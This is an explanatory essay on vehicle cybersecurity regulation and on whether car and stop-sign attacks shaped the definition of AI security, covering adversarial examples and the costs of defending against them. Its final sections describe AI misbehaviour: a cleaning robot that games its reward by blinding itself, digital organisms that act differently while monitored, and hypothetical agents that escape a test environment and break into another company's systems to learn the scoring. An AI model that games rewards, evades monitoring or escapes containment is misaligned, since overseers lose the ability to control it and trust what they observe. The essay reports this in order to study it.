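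Whether an attacker can exploit a vulnerability depends on the circumstances. The attack may work only against a particular software version or from the same Wi-Fi network, and the manufacturer may already have fixed the flaw. About 45% of the 413 vulnerabilities had a high severity rating, which describes how bad a flaw could be, not how often anyone has exploited it.

The US cybersecurity agency keeps a separate catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Only 17 flaws from the study period were relevant to cars, equal to about 4% of the study's total. Even those may overstate the danger to drivers, because cars share chips and software with other products and an attacker may have exploited the flaw in a phone. But the catalog also leaves out any attacks that nobody noticed.

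Totals also depend on which flaws researchers include. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025), by two of the same researchers, counted 1,663 from 2018 to September 2024, or about 246 a year. The newer study's 413 come to about 150 a year. The lower rate doesn't show that cars became safer, because the two papers cover some of the same months. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) examined 649 flaws that people had shown to be exploitable, which makes it a better guide to what an attacker could do. Of these, 236 were failures to control who could use a system, including 75 weak passwords. The paper does not count actual attacks.

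A count also doesn't reflect how many cars each flaw affects. A mistake in one little-used app counts the same as the open port behind the Jeep recall. Basu's team separately scanned 20 open-source projects and found 827 vulnerable libraries, which are ready-made code that many programs can share. One vulnerable library could affect several manufacturers, or none if their cars never run the faulty code.

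The move toward cloud services changes what an attacker can gain. In December 2024, it emerged that data from about 800,000 electric cars made by the Volkswagen group had been openly accessible online for months (gHale, 2026, *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*). The data included precise locations and owners' home addresses, which an attacker could have obtained without breaking into any car's controls. Ethical hackers found the data after a tip from a whistleblower, and criminals are not known to have used it before the company closed the gap.

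Cloud flaws can also have physical effects. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reported a flaw, since fixed, that let strangers open and start every internet-connected car from two large manufacturers. The cause was a basic mistake, a password written into the software. Basu advises carmakers, as the CERT Coordination Center did in 2015, to keep driving controls separate from entertainment and other connected systems.

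### What UN Regulation 155 requires

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on car cybersecurity. The European Union has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not apply it.

Under the regulation, a manufacturer needs one approval for its system for managing cybersecurity, from the design of a car through its years on the road, and another for each type of vehicle. For the second, it must show that it has assessed the risks, added suitable protections and tested them. It must also watch for new attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. These duties would have been relevant to Fiat Chrysler, which learned of the Jeep's vulnerability 18 months before it released an update.

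An annex to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union lists threats and corresponding protections. The threats include forged messages on the CAN bus, malicious software updates and misuse of the manufacturer's servers by its staff. The annex names no incidents, including the Jeep hack and the sensor experiments of 2015.

UN R155 partly covers false sensor signals. Its examples include forged satellite positions, interference with sensors and a magnet used to falsify a gearbox sensor's readings. VicOne's *What is UN R155?* also lists attacks on sensors among the threats from a vehicle's external connections. In June 2023, the countries applying the regulation voted 35 to 0 to improve its explanations and examples of spoofing, and the change took effect in January 2024 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2023).

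The examples do not include altered road signs, but a manufacturer might still have to consider them because the list is not meant to be complete. A 2022 workshop concluded that the regulation's main effect came from its requirement to assess risks, and that the annex should not become a checklist, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022). But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection against threats to electrical or electronic components. A manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a stop sign falls outside this definition because it does not touch any component of the car.

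### Rating the risk of an attack

Many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard, for the assessment. It is voluntary and reflects agreement among experts from 82 companies and 16 nations, according to NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022). Engineers list what needs protection, work out how someone could attack it, and rate the possible harm and how feasible the attack is. They combine the ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. The company then decides whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk.

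The standard's simplest method for rating an attack's feasibility considers only how close the attacker must be. An attack over a long-range network rates high, one from nearby rates medium, and one that needs physical access rates very low. This method works well for the Jeep attack, which would have moved from medium to high when Valasek and Miller found that it worked over the cellular network as well as Wi-Fi.

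The standard's simpler method works badly for theft through a headlight, which it would rate very low because the thief has to touch the car. The standard also suggests a more detailed method that considers the time, expertise and equipment an attacker needs, which should give a more realistic rating to a theft device that anyone can buy.

ISO/SAE 21434 describes a process and leaves it to the manufacturer to identify specific threats. It can therefore cover an altered sign or a false lidar echo only if the company's engineers think of those attacks.

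### US guidance on signs and sensors

American guidance is more specific about sensors but has no legal force. In 2016, NHTSA officials told GAO that they would not decide whether binding rules were needed until at least 2018. The agency's 2022 guidance was still voluntary.

In one of the recommendations, NHTSA asks manufacturers to consider satellite spoofing, altered road signs, the jamming and spoofing of lidar and radar, camera blinding, and false detections by trained models. It cites a source for each, including several of the experiments described earlier. It cites McAfee's tape experiment for signs, Keen Security Lab's research on Autopilot for false detections, Petit and colleagues' 2015 paper for camera blinding, and a news article from the same year about Petit's work for lidar.

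The sensor experiments of 2015 are a documented source of federal advice. The advice is modest, since a manufacturer can "consider" an altered sign without acting on it. The guidance sets no test that a car must pass, such as stopping for a sign with stickers on it.

### Suppliers as a source of risk

A car contains parts and software from many companies, so one supplier's mistake can affect several brands. After the Jeep hack, NHTSA checked whether Harman's radios in Volkswagen, Audi and Bentley cars had the same flaws and found no reason to suspect they did (Claims Journal, 2016).

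Regulation 155 makes the carmaker responsible for this risk. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, and that they must identify the risks suppliers pose and pass security requirements on to them. Under ISO/SAE 21434 and NHTSA's guidance, carmakers and suppliers should also agree on who does what. All three mostly treat suppliers as partners who might make mistakes.

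In a rule issued in January 2025, the US Department of Commerce treated some suppliers as possible attackers. It was concerned that the Chinese or Russian government could order a company to misuse its products' access to American cars. As issued, the rule bans the sale of passenger vehicles with certain connectivity or automated-driving software from companies linked to either country, starting with model year 2027. A ban on importing connectivity hardware from such companies starts with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected passenger vehicles in the United States, even if they build them there.

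Ordinary protections do little against this kind of attacker. For example, code signing does not stop a supplier that holds the signing key, because the supplier can sign a malicious update itself.

A Norwegian investigation of Chinese-built electric buses found that the manufacturer retained access to some of the buses' systems through a cellular connection, according to Carscoops. The authorities were concerned that someone could use this access to shut the buses down, rather than steer them from abroad. The investigation did not report any misuse. Many manufacturers, wherever they are based, keep similar access to deliver updates.

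The American rule would not have applied to those buses, because it covers only vehicles weighing up to about 10,000 pounds. It also does not address altered signs or false sensor signals, which can mislead a car just as easily when none of its software is Chinese or Russian.

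## Did these attacks shape the idea of AI security?

The American rule on Chinese and Russian car software treats a supplier as a possible attacker, whereas most writing on AI security starts with an outsider who tries to manipulate someone else's system. This view of the attacker is older than the Jeep hack and the stop-sign stickers, so neither can be its source, even though both fit it well.

### A definition from January 2015

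In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter on AI that more than 8,000 people eventually signed. A list of research priorities accompanied it. The final version, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, had already appeared in the journal *AI Magazine* in late 2015. It divides the work of making AI behave as intended into four parts:

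- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity means making sure that a system that meets those requirements does not cause harm anyway.
- Security means preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties".
- Control means enabling people to correct a system after it has started to operate.

*Wired* published its account of the Jeep hack six months after the letter. Petit and colleagues presented their sensor attacks that November, and the sticker paper followed in 2017, so none of these could have prompted the definition.

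Researchers had published attacks on cars in 2010 and 2011, and the authors may have known about them, but the paper illustrates security with two software flaws from 2014. Heartbleed let outsiders read private data from the memory of web servers. The flaw in Bash, a program that runs typed commands on many computers, let outsiders run their own commands. Neither flaw involved vehicles or AI. The paper discusses self-driving cars under liability, ethics, verification, validity and human control, but not under security.

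The version printed in late 2015 kept the same examples and did not add the Jeep, although Fiat Chrysler had recalled 1.4 million vehicles that summer. The journal's schedule could explain the omission, so it proves little. The date of the definition is much stronger evidence.

Russell and colleagues make one indirect reference to earlier work on vehicles. In their discussion of verification, they cite HACMS, a DARPA program to build software with mathematical proof that certain flaws are absent. Kathleen Fisher, who ran the program, described it in 2014 under the title "Using formal methods to enable more secure vehicles". Russell and colleagues therefore knew of a program concerned with hacked vehicles, but they cite it for its methods of proof.

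The definition more likely came from ordinary computer security. Since 2002, US federal law has defined information security as protection against unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. Russell and colleagues applied the same idea to AI. They expected AI systems to make up a growing share of the cyber-attack surface as people gave them more critical work, but did not tie this forecast to any incident.

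### How later documents use the car and the sign

An author can cite an attack in passing, use it as the main example, or redefine security because of it. Only the last would show that the attacks shaped the idea of AI security.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) appeared eleven months after the Jeep demonstration. It covers accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behavior that may result from poor design. It leaves security to other researchers and describes it in one line, as the question of what a malicious adversary can do to a machine-learning system. A footnote distinguishes security from abuse. Its example of a security problem is a criminal fooling a face-recognition system, though a hacked car could also have served, and its example of abuse is a criminal training an AI system to break into websites.

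A stop sign does appear in one of the papers they cite. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues showed in early 2016 that digitally altering a picture of a stop sign could make a classifier label it a yield sign. In February 2017, OpenAI warned in its article on adversarial examples that an attacker might do this to a real sign with stickers or paint. Eykholt and colleagues published their test of stickers five months later. The stop sign was already a standard illustration of the danger before anyone had fooled a classifier by putting stickers on a real one.

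Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave it a more prominent place. They use a stop sign to explain how AI systems create weaknesses that people do not have. Changing a few pixels might make a classifier misread a sign that any person would recognize. They add that one attack could make many robots fail at once if they all run identical AI systems. The stop sign example resembles Papernot's altered picture more than the stickers, which anyone can see, but the reference list includes the sticker paper and a 2016 *Wired* article about the Jeep hackers.

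Even this report's focus on attackers predates the stickers. The report grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". The Jeep hack was famous by then and may have influenced the participants, but Brundage and colleagues do not give it as their reason for choosing the topic. They limit their report to intentional harm and leave unintended harm to AI safety research. Amodei and colleagues had done the reverse. Dario Amodei is an author of both documents, so the split looks like a division of labor rather than a disagreement.

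By mid-2018 the altered sign had become a stock example. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined more than 50 papers on defenses and called the sign perhaps the most common scenario used to justify such work. One of the altered signs later went to London's Science Museum, according to slides by Bo Li, who co-wrote the sticker paper, in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023).

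The example also influenced what researchers studied. Shen and colleagues found in 2022 that attacks on stop signs were the most studied kind of attack on driving AI, yet none of the studies had tested the effect on a complete driving system. When they ran such a test in a simulator, attacks that worked well at close range often failed because the car had already recorded the sign. But at 10 miles per hour, an attack could hide the sign long enough for the tracker to delete it.

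*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses stop signs to illustrate rare events rather than attacks. A stop sign may be tilted, partly hidden or displayed on an LED panel. A car should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down, or one printed on a shirt or the side of a bus. For attacks, the paper uses the example of programs that detect intruders and malicious software. Nicholas Carlini is a leading researcher on adversarial examples, so he and his coauthors knew about altered signs.

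NIST's 2025 taxonomy cites the sticker experiment as one example of an attack on physical objects, along with printed eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition. NIST gave a vehicle more prominence in its publicity. Its January 2024 announcement of the previous edition included an illustration of misleading road markings that could send a driverless car into oncoming traffic.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, closely resembles the wording of 2015. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. It describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which closely follows the definition in OpenAI's article, published before the sticker paper. Article 15 does not mention cars or road signs, and it does not apply directly to most cars because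 the Act leaves them to separate EU rules on vehicle approval.

The attacks therefore gave AI security some of its best-known illustrations and led to much research, but none of these documents cites them as a reason for its definition of security. Their influence on practical advice is easier to establish, since NHTSA's guidance to carmakers cites several of the experiments. The attacks were also linked through people such as Tadayoshi Kohno, who worked on the early car-hacking studies, the attack on the Raven surgical robot and the stop-sign stickers.

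Research on spam filters probably did more than research on cars to shape ideas about attacks on trained models. Both Amodei and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues cite "The security of machine learning", a 2010 paper by Marco Barreno and others who had studied such filters. Gilmer and colleagues based their classification of attackers partly on that group's work. Spammers were already changing their messages to get past trained filters, so researchers had real attackers to study.

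### The case for starting with an attacker

Defining security as keeping outsiders from manipulating a system has advantages, wherever the idea came from. Calling a car "secure" means little until someone specifies which attacker it is secure against. Petit and colleagues chose which attacks to try by assuming an outsider with few resources, and that assumption also lets a reader judge how many people could carry them out.

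Describing the attacker also makes a security claim possible to refute. When carmakers said that an attacker needed physical access, Valasek and Miller could test this by attacking a car they had not touched. Similarly, researchers who proposed defenses for trained models usually stated how much an attacker could change an image. Carlini, Athalye and David Wagner used those limits to test earlier proposals and, over several papers, found that 18 defenses were weaker than reported.

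Thinking about attackers also changes which errors matter. A carmaker might accept a model that misreads one sign in a million at random, but not if an attacker can find the one arrangement of stickers that causes the error and put it on any sign. Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, argues in a passage where he departs from its main argument that for security, an error's frequency in random tests matters less than how easily an attacker can find it, repeat it and use it against other models.

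Looking at these systems as an attacker would has also led to repairs. Fiat Chrysler fixed nearly 99% of the recalled vehicles, Tesla added code signing, and Unitree made its cloud service check who owned a robot. These repairs were all to conventional software, and the record for trained models is weaker. After McAfee's test with tape on a speed-limit sign, neither Tesla nor Mobileye planned to change the existing hardware. According to Li's slides, researchers had told 32 companies that were developing or testing autonomous vehicles about a possible vulnerability by April 2021, and twelve had replied and started to investigate.

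The difference is partly technical. An engineer can close an open port and check that it is closed. Retraining a model on stickered signs may stop it from misreading them, but it does not prove that other patterns will fail.

### A sign that someone knocks over

Gilmer and colleagues object that much of the research on adversarial examples involves an attacker who is unlikely to exist. Nearly every defense paper they examined sets the same problem. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image x with the correct label y and may add a change δ, as long as its size stays below a limit ε. The attacker looks for the change that raises the model's loss L the most:

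δ* = argmax L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε.

Researchers then report how often the model mislabels the altered images. The problem is easy to state and compare across papers, which helps to explain its popularity. But the limit ε makes sense as a security measure only if a real attacker has to keep the change that small. Gilmer and colleagues looked for products whose attackers would face such a limit, and for others whose attackers would have more freedom:

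| What the attacker may present to the model | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that seems harmless to people nearby | A television advertisement that makes a voice assistant buy something |
| Anything that delivers a particular message or program | Spam or malicious software |
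| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at an intersection can do almost anything to the stop sign. Instead of computing stickers, they could cover it with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it over. Knocking it over hides it from every angle and in any light, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a real stop sign that had been knocked down.

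Signs fall over in the wind, and some intersections lack a sign they should have. A self-driving car has to be safe in those situations even if nobody has attacked it. Gilmer and colleagues reason that designers must therefore build control systems that can handle errors in detecting stop signs. A car that approaches an unmarked intersection carefully would also be less likely to crash when stickers hide the sign.

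This doesn't answer every concern about stickers. A car that reads a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" has false information, which could be worse than having no information because the sign is missing. People are also likely to notice and report a missing sign, and stickers might stay up longer. But these are claims about particular attackers and cars, which is the kind of detail Gilmer and colleagues were asking for.

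They also point out that a defense can do harm. Many of the defenses they reviewed made the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Suppose that attackers supply a share p of all images. A defense adds a errors per ordinary image and prevents b errors per attacked image. It reduces the total number of errors only if

pb > (1 − p)a, or p > a/(a + b).

The paper reproduces a comparison in which one defense was worthwhile only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. By the formula, that defense reduced the error rate on attacked images by about 13 times as much as it raised the error rate on ordinary ones. Nobody has measured the share of stop signs with adversarial stickers, but it is surely far below 7%. If it were one in a million, even a perfect defense would be worthwhile only if it caused less than about one extra error per million ordinary signs.

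The formula counts all errors equally, which favors leaving the model undefended. An attacker can choose a busy intersection, so an error caused by an attack might do more harm than a random one. Still, the calculation shows why a carmaker might reasonably decline to install a defense that works in the laboratory.

### What stickers reveal about ordinary failures

A good reply to the objection is that stickers show how a model goes wrong, even if no attacker ever uses them. Gilmer and colleagues accept much of this and write that "errors found by adversaries solving an optimization problem are still just errors". They criticize authors for justifying the research as protection against criminals, and would prefer much of it to be presented as an effort to understand and improve models.

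Deliberately searching for errors can reveal failures that random testing would almost never find. The paper cites earlier work on an artificial dataset in which a model made fewer than one error per 100 million random inputs, yet an attacker could still find errors reliably.

Some attacks on driving systems were informative in the same way. A Tesla that follows a lane line made of a few stickers might also follow stray marks on the road, and a lidar detector that needs only ten points to recognize a car might mistake scattered noise for one.

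Hendrycks and colleagues suggest combining research on attacks with research on rare events, because a system built to withstand the worst attacks might also cope better with unusual situations. This may be true, but the evidence from Gilmer and colleagues is discouraging. They tested what was then the best defense for a classifier of handwritten digits, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break while keeping to its limit on the size of changes to the image. When Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit and changed the background around the digit, the defense failed every time. When they drew a random straight line across each image, it took a median of six tries to cause an error.

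A model trained to resist one kind of small change evidently still could not recognize a digit with a line through it. Altered signs are therefore more useful for testing a car's model than for training it. Training the model to ignore those particular stickers might leave it just as likely to misread a bent or dirty sign.

Whether anyone follows up on a model's error can depend on whether people call it a safety problem or a security problem. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) notes that researchers treat adversarial attacks primarily as a security limitation rather than a safety concern. A company that divided its work this way would send a storm-damaged sign to the safety team and a sign with stickers to the security team, even if the same model misread both for the same reason.

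### Insiders, suppliers and ordinary errors

The outside-attacker view also barely covers people who have permission to use or change a system. The word "unauthorized" in the 2015 definition is somewhat broader, since it would include the former employee of the Texas dealership who disabled customers' cars with a colleague's login, and arguably an employee who exceeds the limits of the job. But it does not naturally cover a company that misuses its own product.

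The car industry provided an example of this in 2015, the year of the Jeep hack. That September, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only during the test. Nobody had broken into the cars, and code signing would not have helped, because the software really did come from Volkswagen. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the case as a warning that AI systems may also have an incentive to behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

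A supplier that signs its own software can pose a similar problem, which the American rule on connected cars addresses by excluding certain suppliers.

Later research on AI security pays more attention to these risks. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. The researchers list adversarial attacks, along with model theft, as high-stakes versions of traditional security threats. Respondents rated controlling who can use a system and protecting its supply chain as highly important, but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in either area. Oversight of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, ranked fourth overall. Only 53 of the 515 specialists contacted took part, and nine of them rated the work on agents, so its exact rank is not very reliable.

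Russell and colleagues' definition of security also leaves out ordinary errors, which nobody intends. They covered errors under "verification" and "validity", and the ability to correct a system under "control". Their definition of security was narrow because it was only one of these four categories. It becomes misleading when people use it to define everything that can make an AI system unsafe. For example, a car that no outsider can tamper with could still stop for a picture of a stop sign on a shirt.

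The parts also affect one another. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an attacker can take control of an AI system through weaknesses in the conventional software around it. The Jeep attack worked in essentially this way, although the Jeep had no AI to control. Such an attack could succeed even against an AI system that pursues the goals people intend, which is the aim of alignment, and better network security would not correct a system that has the wrong goal.

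### When the AI system is the intruder

An AI system can also defeat a safeguard without an attacker. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose designers reward it for an environment free of messes. The robot might disable its own vision so that it finds no messes. Petit and colleagues had to aim a laser at a camera to achieve a similar effect. The robot's fault lies in what its designers reward, so detecting lasers or keeping out intruders would not prevent it.

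The 2015 research priorities already addressed this possibility in a part about long-term risks. There, Russell and colleagues went beyond their short definition of security and wrote that computer security might have to defend against attacks from "within" a system as well as from external actors. If researchers could not solve the problems of validity and control, they wrote, "containers" might be useful for AI systems that could otherwise do harm. They added that if containing AI systems in general proved too difficult, designing a system and its container together might work better.

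Hendrycks and colleagues describe a small precedent for a system that evades its safeguards. Simple digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and change over generations, evolved to "play dead" while a monitor was running and behaved differently afterwards. In a more serious hypothetical case, a company tests AI agents for their hacking skills in an environment meant to contain them, and the agents break out and enter another company's computers to learn how the test is scored.

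To the second company, the agents would be outside attackers, and the usual definition of security would fit well. It would fit the first company's position much less well, because that company created the agents, gave them their task and set up the environment that failed to contain them. No outsider manipulated the agents, so checking the identity of everyone who sent them instructions would not address the cause.

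Some protections work against both outside intruders and a system's own AI agents. A restricted network connection can keep an intruder out and an agent in, and monitoring can detect either. But engineers who expect attacks only from outside may watch incoming traffic and give the agents inside more access than they need.
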